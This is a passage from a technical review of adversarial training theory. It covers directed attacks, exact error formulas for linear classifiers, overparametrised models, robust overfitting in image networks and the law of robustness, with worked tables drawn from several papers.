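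The two-point rise for ResNet34 could be chance, but error rose in all four comparisons, and by more in the other three. However, with only 500 training images, even models given standard training misclassified at least 40% of unmasked test images, so a reader could conclude from the table alone that the harm occurs only in models too inaccurate to be useful.

### Birds in bad light

The Waterbirds experiments answer that objection. The task is to tell water birds from land birds in 256×256-pixel images, which Clarysse and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto random backgrounds. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Even with the smallest training sets in the sample-size comparison, networks given standard training misclassified fewer than 10% of unperturbed test images.

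Because the bird and background are separate layers, an attack can target the bird alone. The illumination attack brightens or darkens the bird by up to 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. At test time, the attacker tries 65 brightness levels and uses the most damaging one. The second attack simulates motion blur with a filter up to 15 pixels wide, and the attacker again tries every width.

With 20 training images, robust error under the illumination attack rose steadily with the training budget. Susceptibility fell slightly, but standard error rose much more. Above around 200 images, adversarial training gave lower robust error than standard training. Two other designs, VGG19 and DenseNet121, also did worse with adversarial training on small samples and better on large ones. Under motion blur, adversarial training raised robust error only slightly with 20 images and already lowered it with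 50.

The result has limited practical use because these sample sizes are far below those of ordinary image datasets, though they are plausible for someone adapting a pretrained network to a rare class of objects. The figures for the two attacks also differ too much for either to serve as a rule of thumb for other tasks.

The last experiment is closest to the theorem because it uses a linear model with far fewer examples than dimensions. The classifier distinguishes a pointing index finger from an L-shaped hand gesture in 200×200-pixel near-infrared pictures. The 300 training pictures show ten people, and the 200 test pictures show ten others. The attacker again places a black square on the picture. Robust error increased with the size of the square used in training. Images of the model's weights show more weight on the background after training with squares 10 and 25 pixels wide, which is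 the shift from signal to noise that the formula predicts.

### Stronger training attacks and early stopping

Clarysse and colleagues found that, with directed attacks and few training examples, stronger training attacks increased robust error. Poor results from adversarial training are commonly attributed instead to training attacks that were too weak, since networks trained on weak attacks can fail badly against stronger ones, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

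The training attack used the gradient of the loss to choose K promising mask positions and then took the worst of these, because trying every position would have been too slow. Raising K makes the attack stronger. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, a higher K lowered susceptibility but raised standard error by more, so robust error went up. A stronger attack is better at covering the part of the image that shows the class, so the network learns less from that part.

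Early stopping is a standard remedy for overfitting. The modeller keeps the version of the network with the lowest robust error on held-out images instead of training until it fits every example. On Waterbirds with 20 images and the illumination attack, early stopping narrowed the gap, but robust error was still higher with adversarial training (33.5%) than with standard training (29.1%). Poor tuning of the learning rate or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) is also unlikely to explain the gap, because Clarysse and colleagues chose both to minimise held-out robust error.

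### ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks

The theorem concerns an attacker who knows which feature is the signal. A corollary extends it to ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. An ℓ1 attacker does the most damage to a linear model by changing only the feature with the largest weight, by as much as the limit allows. If that feature is the signal, the attack is the same as the one in the theorem. The proof assumes that r/2 exceeds the noise margin, as it does in the worked example. After training at ε_tr = 4.5 in that example, the signal weight is still about three times the largest weight on any noise feature, because the noise weight is spread over 999 features.

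In this model, adversarial training against an ℓ2 attack returns exactly the standard classifier, provided the attack budget ε is smaller than the margin of the training data, which is about 7.4 in the example. The attack lowers every margin by ε times the length of the weight vector. The maximum-margin problem fixes that length at 1, so every margin falls by the same amount and the best weights do not change.

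Training against an ℓ∞ attack can help a great deal. Like the directed attack, the ℓ∞ attack lowers the signal by ε, but it also attacks every noise feature at the same time. Whether noise weights are still useful depends on how strongly single noise features correlate with the labels by accident. This correlation is the average of the feature times the label over the 50 training examples, and the largest of the 999 averages is typically about 0.5 in absolute value. Once ε exceeds that value, the attack reduces the margin through any noise weight by more than the weight adds. The classifier then uses only the signal, and for training budgets between about 0.5 and 6 it makes no errors on new data. Training on the directed attack does harm because that attack weakens the signal while leaving the noise intact. At a budget of 4.5, both attacks weaken the signal equally, but robust error against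 the directed attack is 30% after training on the directed attack and zero after training on the ℓ∞ attack.

This calculation requires the signal to lie in a single coordinate. The theorem on directed attacks holds for a signal in any direction, as long as the attack is along that direction, but the ℓ∞ result does not. If the signal is spread across many coordinates, an ℓ∞ attacker can shift all of them at once and reduce the signal by much more than ε.

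The effect also depends on the learner. Clarysse and colleagues conjecture that directed attacks would also mislead a classifier that maximises the margin for weights with a fixed ℓ1 norm, as AdaBoost does. In their model this holds only for extreme attack budgets. The margin of such a classifier is a weighted average of the signal left after the attack (r/2 − ε_tr) and the best margin its weights can get from noise (below about 0.5 in the example), so it puts all its weight on whichever is larger. It therefore learns the true rule until the attack has removed more than nine tenths of the signal, and then relies entirely on noise.

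Adversarial training against undirected attacks did not raise the robust error of neural networks, even when data were scarce. Clarysse and colleagues trained and tested networks on Waterbirds with ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.2 and ℓ∞ attacks of radius 2/255, using AutoAttack for evaluation. In both cases, adversarial training raised standard error but lowered susceptibility enough to reduce robust error. Under the ℓ2 attack, this held even with only 20 training images. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the normally trained networks failed on every image.

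### Hard examples and untested remedies

The theorem assumes that every example has the same amount of signal. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a model in which some examples, called hard, have a signal weaker than the attack budget. Training on more hard examples raises standard accuracy on new hard examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. The attack can reverse their signal, so it fools a classifier more often the better the classifier has learned to use that signal. On examples whose signal exceeds the budget, standard and robust accuracy both fall as the number of hard training examples grows. Because these attacks are not consistent in the sense used here, adding hard examples worsens the harm, whereas more data removes the harm that Clarysse and colleagues describe.

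Other researchers have proposed robust self-training and budgets that vary from one example to the next to reduce the loss of standard accuracy. Clarysse and colleagues did not test either method, but they doubt that such methods would work against directed attacks, because these attacks weaken every feature that is informative about the class. They suggest that with few examples it may be better not to train on attacks that remove much of the class information, even if the model will face those attacks later. Standard training and ℓ∞ training both beat training on the directed attack in the linear model, which supports this advice, but it remains a hypothesis for neural networks.

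## Linear classification: exact error formulas in high dimensions

An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack can change every feature, so its effect is harder to calculate than that of the directed attacks above, which change only the signal. When n and d grow together, the errors of a linear classifier still converge to limits given by exact formulas. These formulas show when an accurate classifier is fragile, which training budget works best, and how much of the robust error comes from mistakes the classifier makes without an attack.

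### Two numbers that determine both errors

In the model of Tanner and colleagues, the inputs are Gaussian and the label is the sign of a true score, $\theta_0^\top x/\sqrt d$, possibly after added noise. The trained classifier predicts the sign of a learned score. If we divide each score by its standard deviation, we get two standard normal variables with some correlation c. This correlation is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, measured after scaling the features to equal variance. Without label noise, the classifier is wrong when the two scores have opposite signs, so

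$$\text{standard error}=\frac{\arccos c}{\pi}.$$

The attacker can shift the learned score by a limited amount. Let b be the largest possible shift, divided by the standard deviation of the learned score. This is the scaled budget. A correct prediction flips if its score lies within b of zero, which gives

$$\text{boundary error}=2\int_0^{b}\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,\nu}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right)\frac{e^{-\nu^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,d\nu .$$

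The integral adds up the probability of each learned score ν between 0 and b, times the probability that the true score has the same sign. The factor of 2 covers negative scores.

Two noiseless classifiers show how the terms combine:

| Cosine c | Scaled budget b | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 14.4% | 14.6% | 29.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 20.5% | 4.2% | 24.7% |

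The less accurate classifier is more robust because the same attacker can shift its score by only a third as much. If both had a scaled budget of b = 0.3, the classifier with cosine 0.8 would have a robust error of 34.1% and be both less accurate and less robust than the other. For a fixed b, a higher cosine raises the boundary error but lowers the standard error by more, so robust error falls. Accuracy and robustness can therefore conflict in this model only if the available classifiers differ in b.

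The scaled budget is

$$b=\varepsilon_{te}\,\frac{\sqrt{\hat\theta^\top\Sigma_v\hat\theta}}{\sqrt{\hat\theta^\top\Sigma_x\hat\theta}},$$

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_v describes how far the attacker can move in each direction. Under an ordinary ℓ2 attack Σ_v is the identity, and b is large for classifiers that put long weights on features with little variance.

Label noise sets a lower bound on the standard error. If the noise has half the standard deviation of the true score, even a classifier with the true weights misclassifies 14.8% of new examples.

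### From thousands of weights to a few equations

To use these formulas, we need the values of c and b that training produces. Training chooses d weights to minimise a sum over n random examples, but in the proportional regime c and b converge to limits that don't depend on the particular sample. We can compute these limits in two ways.

The first is the Gaussian min-max theorem, which Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, use for two Gaussian classes. They rewrite the training problem as a minimisation over the weights θ and a maximisation over an auxiliary vector u with one entry per example. The random part of the data, an n × d matrix Z of independent normal numbers, then appears only in the product $u^\top Z\theta$. The theorem allows them to replace this product by

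$$\|\theta\|_2\,g^\top u+\|u\|_2\,h^\top\theta,$$

where g and h are random vectors with n and d entries. The new problem has the same limiting solution in the respects that matter, and it is much simpler because n + d random numbers have taken the place of nd. In high dimensions, averages over the entries of g and h become constants. What remains is an optimisation over a handful of numbers, including the overlap of the weights with the true direction, the length of their remaining part and their dual norm. A computer solves it quickly.

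Tanner and colleagues instead construct a message-passing algorithm that reaches the minimum of the adversarial training loss when it converges. A short recursion called state evolution tracks the algorithm's average behaviour from one step to the next. At convergence, the recursion becomes eight equations in eight unknowns. Four equations contain the loss function and the training budget, and the other four contain the covariance of the data, the shape of the training attack and the true weights. The solution gives c and b.

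Simulations of moderate size agree well with both sets of formulas. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi used 400 dimensions, and Tanner and colleagues used 1,000. These results describe the fully trained classifier.

### Robust and fragile blocks of features

If all features have the same variance and the attack is equally strong in every direction, b is the same for every weight vector. A classifier with a higher cosine then has lower standard and robust error, and with enough data both standard and adversarial training find nearly the true direction. Tanner and colleagues prove that the gap between the two methods shrinks at least as fast as d/n for both types of error. This matches Kumano's result for Gaussian classes whose signal directions are all equally noisy.

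To study conflicts, Tanner and colleagues introduce the Block Feature Model. It divides the features into blocks, each with its own variance, importance for the label, exposure to the attacker and degree of protection in training. They describe the features by two measures:

- Usefulness is the average of the label times the true score, so it shows how well the score predicts the label.
- Robustness is the same average after the attacker has lowered the score as far as the budget allows.

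Both measures also apply to a single block, using only that block's part of the score.

Suppose the features form two blocks that each contribute half the variance of the true score, which has standard deviation 1. Features have variance 1 in the robust block and 0.01 in the fragile block, so the fragile block needs a weight vector ten times as long to contribute equally. Both blocks have a usefulness of 0.40. Under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.1, the robust block has a robustness of 0.33 and the fragile block has a robustness of −0.31. The attacked fragile block therefore points to the wrong class on average, much like the weak features that Tsipras and colleagues describe.

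The next table keeps the true weights on the robust block and multiplies those on the fragile block by a common factor. The errors follow from the formulas for c and b:

| Factor on the fragile block | Standard error | Robust error, ε = 0.1 | Robust error, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true weights) | 0% | 52.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.3 | 15.7% | 30.2% | 17.0% |
| 0.1 | 21.8% | 27.8% | 22.4% |
| 0 | 25.0% | 29.1% | 25.4% |

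At the larger budget, cutting the fragile weights to a tenth nearly halves the robust error, and removing them completely does slightly worse than that. At the smaller budget, cutting them to a tenth quadruples the robust error because the lost accuracy far outweighs the protection. Training with a budget much larger than the real threat could therefore leave a model less robust than one trained without adversarial training.

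Tanner and colleagues simulated two such blocks, equally useful but unequally robust, and compared training attacks that concentrated on the robust block, on the fragile block, or on neither. With plenty of data, concentrating the training attack more on the fragile block lowered the boundary error but raised the standard error, so their sum could rise or fall. Uniform protection did well because an equal attack on all features already damages the fragile ones most. It was also effective on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, as was protecting each direction in inverse proportion to its variance.

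### Directions that cost nothing to defend

Whether a defence reduces accuracy depends on how the attack aligns with the true weights. Tanner and colleagues compared attacks concentrated along the true weights with attacks concentrated in directions that are, on average, perpendicular to them. In both cases, they trained and tested against the same kind of attack, with abundant training data.

For the perpendicular attacks, a large enough training budget reduced the boundary error to zero, leaving only the standard error. The label does not depend on these directions, so any weight on them comes from noise in the training data, and removing it does not reduce accuracy. Attacks along the true weights, however, target features needed for classification. For these attacks, the robust error had a single minimum at an intermediate training budget, which a modeller would have to find by testing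 on held-out data.

This offers a way to predict, before training, how much a defence will reduce accuracy. If attackers can mainly change features that are irrelevant to the class, such as the background of a photograph, adversarial training should reduce accuracy only slightly. But the prediction requires knowing which features are irrelevant, and in images these are rarely separate from the relevant ones.

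Tanner and colleagues also asked whether adversarial training is equivalent to ridge regularisation. Even when they tuned the ridge penalty for the lowest standard error at each sample ratio, the result still depended on the training budget. For small budgets, adversarial training is close to ordinary training with two added penalties, one proportional to the length of the weight vector and one to its square, where length is measured in the geometry of the training attack. A ridge penalty has only the squared term and treats all directions alike.

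### The separability threshold

The next results concern two Gaussian classes with means +μ and −μ and equal noise in every direction. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi call a training set robustly separable if some linear classifier gets every training example right under every allowed attack, that is, if

$$y_i\,\theta^\top x_i-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*>0\quad\text{for every } i .$$

They prove that this changes abruptly with the sample ratio. Below a threshold value of n/d the training set is almost certainly robustly separable, and above it almost certainly not. For ℓ2 attacks, with V for the length of μ and Z for a standard normal variable, their threshold can be written as

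$$\left(\frac nd\right)^{\!*}=\max_{0\le c<1}\ \frac{1-c^2}{\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\ \varepsilon+Z-cV)^2\big]} .$$

If a unit weight vector has cosine c with μ, a typical example has a margin of cV plus noise. The denominator is the average squared amount by which examples fall short of the required margin ε. The numerator is the squared length of the weight vector's component perpendicular to μ, which the classifier can use to make up those shortfalls by fitting noise. With more examples, the classifier has to make up more shortfalls with the same perpendicular length.

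With V = 1, the threshold is about 3.7 examples per dimension without an attack, 1.5 at ε = 0.5 and 0.7 at ε = 1. A stronger training attack therefore lowers the number of examples per dimension beyond which the model cannot fit the training set perfectly.

As in the previous section's model, adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks does not change standard error while the data are robustly separable. Once the data are no longer separable, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that a larger budget lowered the standard error at every sample ratio they tried.

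Their equations give the following values for n/d = 2 and V = 1. The robust error uses a fixed test budget of 0.5.

| Training budget | Cosine with μ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 0.58 | 28% | 47% |
| Just below 1.22 | 0.82 | 21% | 38% |
| (Bayes classifier) | 1 | 16% | 31% |

The value 1.22 is the length of the average of $y_ix_i$ over the training set, and any larger budget makes the weights zero. Just below 1.22, the weights are so small that the loss is almost linear over the range of the scores, so the best direction is that of the average. When the classes have equal noise in every direction, no method can do better without prior knowledge of μ. A very strong ridge penalty gives the same direction, so the improvement comes from regularisation and does not require an attack.

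Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi plot robust errors that look less favourable and, for ℓ2 attacks, always rise with ε. This is because their curves use the same ε in training and testing, so as ε grows, the classifier improves but faces a stronger attacker.

The pattern is different for ℓ∞ attacks. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi drew the entries of μ from a normal distribution, so the signal was spread over many features. While the data were robustly separable, adversarial training raised the standard error. Once the attack budget was too large for the data to be robustly separable, increasing it further first lowered the standard error and then raised it again, with a turning point that depended on n/d. They found a similar pattern for ℓ1 attacks.

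The initial harm under ℓ∞ attacks probably has the same cause as in regression, where the ℓ1 penalty did not suit a spread-out signal. The explanation for the final rise is clearer. The most robust rule against ℓ∞ attacks ignores useful features whose mean is smaller than the budget.

For both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, the standard error of these classifiers fell steadily as n/d grew, without the peak that least squares has near n = d.

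### Choosing the training budget

In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Linear Classification*, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis varied the training budget ε_tr and the test budget ε_te separately. They found that setting the two equal is usually not the best choice, even though the model then trains on the attack it will face.

The theory covers two Gaussian classes and labels generated from a true score, with correlated features and attacks in various norms. The main curves are for two Gaussian classes with equal noise in every direction, the hinge loss used in support vector machines, and almost no ridge penalty. The ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature by up to ε/√d. This scaling keeps the problem meaningful as d grows, because a mean vector of length 1 has entries of about 1/√d. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.5, the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.005,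 while the noise in each feature has standard deviation 1.

For test budgets of 0.5 and 0.9, the training budget that gave the lowest robust error was typically larger than the test budget, and it fell as n/d grew. Taheri and colleagues saw the same behaviour on MNIST. When examples are scarce, training against an attack also helps keep the weights from fitting noise, and a stronger attack does this better.

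The effect on standard error also depended on the sample ratio n/d. At very low ratios, all training budgets gave about the same standard error. At intermediate ratios, adversarial training lowered standard error, and at high ratios, a larger budget raised it. The result at very low ratios differs somewhat from that of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, who saw harm from ℓ∞ training while the data were separable. The two groups agree that the gain appears after the data stop being robustly separable and that increasing the budget eventually reduces accuracy.

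For ℓ2 attacks and equal noise, the best training budget does not depend on the test budget. Both errors fall as the angle between the learned weights and μ shrinks, so, as Taheri and colleagues point out, the best training budget is the one that gives the smallest angle. They also prove that if μ has length 1 and the test budget is at most 1, every training budget between 0 and 1 leads to the lowest possible robust error with unlimited data.

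None of these results holds for every attack. Against the directed attacks in the previous section, the best training budget was zero for every test budget. The two-block example also shows that too large a training budget can substantially increase error when features differ in robustness. A modeller with the resources should try several training budgets, including some above the expected attack, and compare robust errors on held-out data.

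### How much of the robust error is the model's fault?

Even the true classifier can have a high robust error. If an input lies close to the true boundary, an attacker can move it across, and the classifier is then counted as wrong even though it labels the new input correctly. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) separates these cases from real mistakes by allowing only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged.

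This is a strict version of consistency because, without label noise, a perturbation could change the true score without changing its sign, and therefore without changing the label. The error under these restricted attacks is therefore a lower bound on the error under all label-preserving attacks, and the ordinary robust error is an upper bound.

For a linear model the restriction means that the perturbation must be perpendicular to the true weights. The attacker can then exploit only the part of the learned weights that points away from the true direction. For Gaussian inputs with equal variance, this multiplies the scaled budget by the sine of the angle between the learned and true weights, √(1 − c²). With an ordinary scaled budget of 0.3, the errors are:

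| Cosine c | Standard error | Robust error, all attacks | Robust error, true score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.5% | 34.1% | 28.3% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 29.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 23.6% | 0% |

A perfect classifier fails on 23.6% of examples under unrestricted attacks, and in this model no training method could fix that without reducing accuracy. Under restricted attacks, its error is zero. As the classifier improves from cosine 0.8 to 0.9, its error falls by 8 points under restricted attacks and by 5 points under unrestricted attacks.

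Vilucchio and colleagues found the same difference in trained models. They used the exact formulas to plot the errors of linear classifiers against n/d for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and checked the curves against simulations in 500 dimensions. All errors fell as n/d rose. The usual and restricted robust errors started at the same value, because a classifier that has learned nothing is perpendicular to the true weights, but the restricted error fell faster. More data therefore reduces the model's own mistakes under attack by more than the drop in the usual robust error.

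In high dimensions, an attacker can easily exploit the remaining errors in the learned weights. Suppose the cosine between the learned and true weights is 0.9 and an ℓ2 attacker may change an input by 5% of its typical length. An attack that leaves the true score unchanged can then flip the prediction on about 17% of inputs with 100 features and about 97% with 10,000. As in the regression example, the attacker puts the whole change in one direction, in this case the direction in which the learned weights are wrong. The danger is smaller when a few directions hold more of the variance, provided the true weights lie along the direction with the most variance. Even then, errors in the weights on low-variance directions are the easiest to exploit, as in the fragile block above.

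With a finite number of examples per dimension (n/d), such attacks always exist in this model. Even the best estimator does not recover the true direction exactly when the true weights are spread over all features and can take any value. If the weights are sparse or limited to a few values, exact recovery may be possible once n/d is large enough.

The formula suggests two defences. One is to bring the learned weights closer to the true ones, which usually takes more data or a better estimator. The other is to penalise the norm dual to the attack, which Vilucchio and colleagues note is also supported by earlier theory. Adversarial training already includes this penalty in its loss, but it shrinks weights regardless of whether they are errors or part of the signal.

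## Overparametrised models and fitting the training data exactly

A linear model has one weight per input feature, so it cannot show what happens when the model grows and the input stays the same. Neural networks are often overparametrised, meaning they have many more parameters than training examples, and can fit every example exactly. Such a fit usually does little harm to standard accuracy. For accuracy under attack, there are theoretical reasons both for and against extra parameters.

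### Added width in a random features model

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, worked out the exact effect of width for a simple network with N hidden units. Their random features model predicts

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\theta_\ell\,\sigma(w_\ell^\top x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(z,0)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The vectors $w_\ell$ are random directions of length 1 that stay fixed, and training chooses only the output weights $\theta_\ell$. The targets are a linear function with a weight vector of length 1, plus noise of variance τ². Training and testing use the same ℓ2 budget ε.

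When the numbers of hidden units (N), examples (n) and dimensions (d) grow together with n/d and N/n fixed, the adversarial risk converges to a limit that depends on an optimisation over five scalar variables. In simulations with 100 dimensions and 300 examples, the risk was close to this limit.

Without an attack, the risk peaks at N = n and is lowest when the width grows without limit. With an attack and three examples per dimension, Hassani and Javanmard found a different pattern:

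- For ε up to 0.5 without noise, or up to 0.05 with τ² = 0.5, the adversarial risk is lowest at a finite width of more than one unit per example. Units added beyond that width raise it.
- For ε of 1 or more, the risk rises with width, peaks and then falls, but it never drops below 1 + τ², the risk of always predicting zero.

The peak moves to larger N/n as ε grows, much as the double-descent peak did in linear regression. With more examples per dimension, increasing the width can start to raise the risk while N is still below n. In one noise setting at ε = 0.1, the risk rose over the whole range of widths when there were 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension. At these ratios, a network with a tenth as many units as examples already has at least ten units per dimension, enough to approximate the linear target closely.

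A rough calculation from their formulas suggests why extra units do harm. The attack adds ε times the network's slope (the length of its gradient) to each error, and the slope is nearly the same at almost every input. If we split the learned function into a linear part with weights b and a nonlinear remainder, then

$$\text{slope}^2\approx\|b\|^2+\tfrac14\|\theta\|^2 .$$

Only the linear part helps to predict new targets. The remainder can fit the training error left by the linear part, and when N is much larger than n, the output weights needed for this have a norm proportional to only √(n/N). Memorising the training targets therefore adds almost no slope in a very wide network, while a useful linear part adds as much as before. Adversarial training then shrinks b and memorises the targets, so the network predicts values close to zero on new inputs.

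The target here is linear and the first layer is not trained, which favours narrow networks. On a task that needs many units to represent the true function, increasing the width could keep helping up to a larger size.

### Stopping short of an exact fit, even without noise

Fitting the training data exactly can raise adversarial risk even when the targets contain no noise, as Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. They studied ridge regression on independent standard normal features, trained without adversarial perturbations. As the penalty λ approaches zero, the solution becomes the minimum-norm exact fit. At test time, the attacker may use only ℓ2 perturbations perpendicular to the true weights θ₀, as in the restricted attacks of Vilucchio and colleagues.

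Let θ₀ have length 1. Write P for the error of the learned weights along θ₀ and Q for the length of their component perpendicular to θ₀. The risks are

$$SR=P^2+Q^2,\qquad AR=SR+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\varepsilon\,Q\sqrt{SR}+\varepsilon^2Q^2 .$$

The standard risk weighs the two errors equally, but the attacker can exploit only Q. With four dimensions per example and ε = 0.4, the exact formulas give:

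| Model | P² | Q² | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Ridge, λ = 3 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Always zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Even with correct data, the exact fit has an error perpendicular to θ₀, because the training inputs span only a quarter of the directions and the projection of θ₀ onto that span points in a different direction from θ₀. The exact fit's adversarial risk is higher than that of a model that always predicts zero. As the ridge penalty λ increases from zero, it at first removes perpendicular error faster than it adds error along θ₀, which lowers the adversarial risk but slightly raises the standard risk. Simulations with 1,000 examples agreed with the formulas at this budget, and the best λ increased with d/n. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect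 to a ridge penalty.

Donhauser and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.1, using 1,000 examples with 8,000 features, only one of which determined the label. Both standard and robust error rose substantially when they reduced the ridge penalty well past the point where the classifier withstood the attack on every training example. Early stopping avoided much of this increase.

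These attacks push about 8% of training examples across the true boundary, which acts like label noise. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the training with consistent perturbations, which do not cross that boundary. The robust errors were similar and regularisation still helped, so wrong labels do not explain the effect.

They conjecture that the difference arises because the strength of the penalty affects which margins training enlarges. With a strong penalty, the loss is almost linear and training enlarges the average margin, which favours the one informative feature. With a weak penalty, training enlarges the smallest margin. In high dimensions the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so raising every margin requires weight on many features, and an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit all of them. The simulations support this explanation, since robust error rose and fell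 with the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm.

Donhauser and colleagues also found that flipping enough training labels to make an exact fit impossible lowered the robust error of the unregularised classifier. They do not recommend adding wrong labels, because a well-tuned ridge penalty always did better.

### Spikes at the training points

The results so far concern particular training methods. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) bounds the adversarial risk of every method that fits noisy training targets exactly, including any neural network that does so. The bound assumes that the inputs are spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional cube and that the true function is smooth.

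Suppose we change a good estimate of the true function only at the training points, setting it to the observed targets there. The standard risk stays the same because a new input almost never coincides with a training point. But an attacker who can move the input onto a training point causes an error as large as the noise in that point's target. If several training points are within reach, the attacker picks the one with the largest noise. That noise is typically 1.8 standard deviations with 10 points in reach, 2.7 with 100 and 3.4 with 1,000.

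Peng and Yang prove that no exact fit can improve on this construction by more than a constant factor. Its adversarial risk is that of the best method of any kind plus the expected largest squared noise among the training points within the adversary's reach. The number of such points is proportional to nεᵈ. When that number is small, the extra risk is about nεᵈ. When it is large, the extra risk grows like log(nεᵈ), and the exact fit does worse than always predicting zero.

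More data can therefore make an exact fit less robust. If ε equals (log n/n)^(1/d), a perturbation can reach roughly log n training points. Increasing the sample from n to n² without changing ε raises the adversarial risk from order log log n to order log n. The extra points add spikes to the fitted function, so a perturbation of the same size can reach a worse spike.

Higher dimension can reduce the damage from spikes because the same number of points lies farther apart. The critical radius, at which the attacker can start to reach training points, is of order n^(−1/d) for n points in d dimensions. For 10,000 points, n^(−1/d) is 0.0001 in one dimension, 0.1 in four and about 0.32 in eight. The benefit is limited to the damage from spikes, since a general smooth function is harder to estimate in higher dimensions.

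Peng and Yang tested the theory on curves with one input and noise of variance 0.5. They compared a local polynomial fit, which smooths out the noise, with a version that fits every target exactly by giving unlimited weight to the nearest training point. For one curve with 80 examples, the smooth and exact fits had similar standard risks of 0.07 and 0.09, but their adversarial risks at ε = 0.05 were 0.16 and 0.83. For another curve at ε = 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 lowered the smooth fit's adversarial risk from 0.19 to 0.12 but raised the exact fit's from 1.23 to 2.25.

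They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, the standard risk rose by 14%, while the adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.3 to 3.0. With seven features the adversarial risk rose less steeply, as the theory predicts, although the extra features also improved the predictions.

A model can avoid the damage from exact fitting by missing the noisiest targets. If it is allowed to miss each target by up to a large enough multiple of √(log n), the best adversarial risk has the same order as it would without any requirement to fit the data. A fixed tolerance is not enough once adversarial perturbations can reach training points.

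This mechanism cannot fully explain the fragility of image networks. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much farther apart than the usual attack budget, so an attacker who starts from a new image can rarely reach a training image with a different label. Spikes could matter here only if a training image affected the network's predictions well beyond the image itself.

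### Robust overfitting in image networks

Image networks do lose robustness when adversarial training continues for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this robust overfitting: the robust error on training images keeps falling while the robust error on test images rises. They measured it under ℓ∞ attacks with PGD:

| Dataset (2020 results) | ε | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
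|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, error was lowest shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, the size of the training steps. Changing the rate more smoothly did not prevent the later rise in error. Under ℓ2 attacks, the rise was smaller on the three datasets of small images but even larger on ImageNet. The lowest errors are slightly too low because Rice and colleagues selected them using the test images.

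Early stopping was the most effective simple remedy. It brought ordinary adversarial training to 43.2% robust error on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 43.4% originally reported for TRADES, a more elaborate method. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error also rose, to 50.6%. Penalties on the weights and several ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images could do better, but the results varied widely from one training pass to the next.

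Robust error followed a double-descent curve as networks grew, but it also rose during training at every network size. Comparing fully trained networks therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of training for too long.

Later work suggests that an exact fit need not be harmful. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that some large networks fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still have low robust error on new data, provided the classes are well separated, the data are of good quality and the perturbations are small enough. The proof constructs these networks, so it does not show that gradient descent finds them. Shi and colleagues also find that some gap between training and test performance under attack is inevitable.

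*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) reviews several remedies for robust overfitting, including learned smoothing of the network and training that treats the attacked examples driving the overfitting differently from the others. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Li and Li of how adversarial training can produce both good standard accuracy and robust overfitting. No single cause of robust overfitting has emerged. Donhauser and colleagues show that it can occur in linear models without label noise, but their results do not establish that image networks overfit for the same reason.

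### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, reach a conclusion that seems to favour large models. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a prediction can change per unit of distance moved by the input. Let the inputs have length about 1 and the targets contain noise of variance σ². If a model with N parameters has a training error below σ² by a fixed amount, then with high probability

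$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. A model with about n parameters can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √d. A constant that does not grow with the dimension requires about nd parameters, or roughly 150 million for CIFAR-10.

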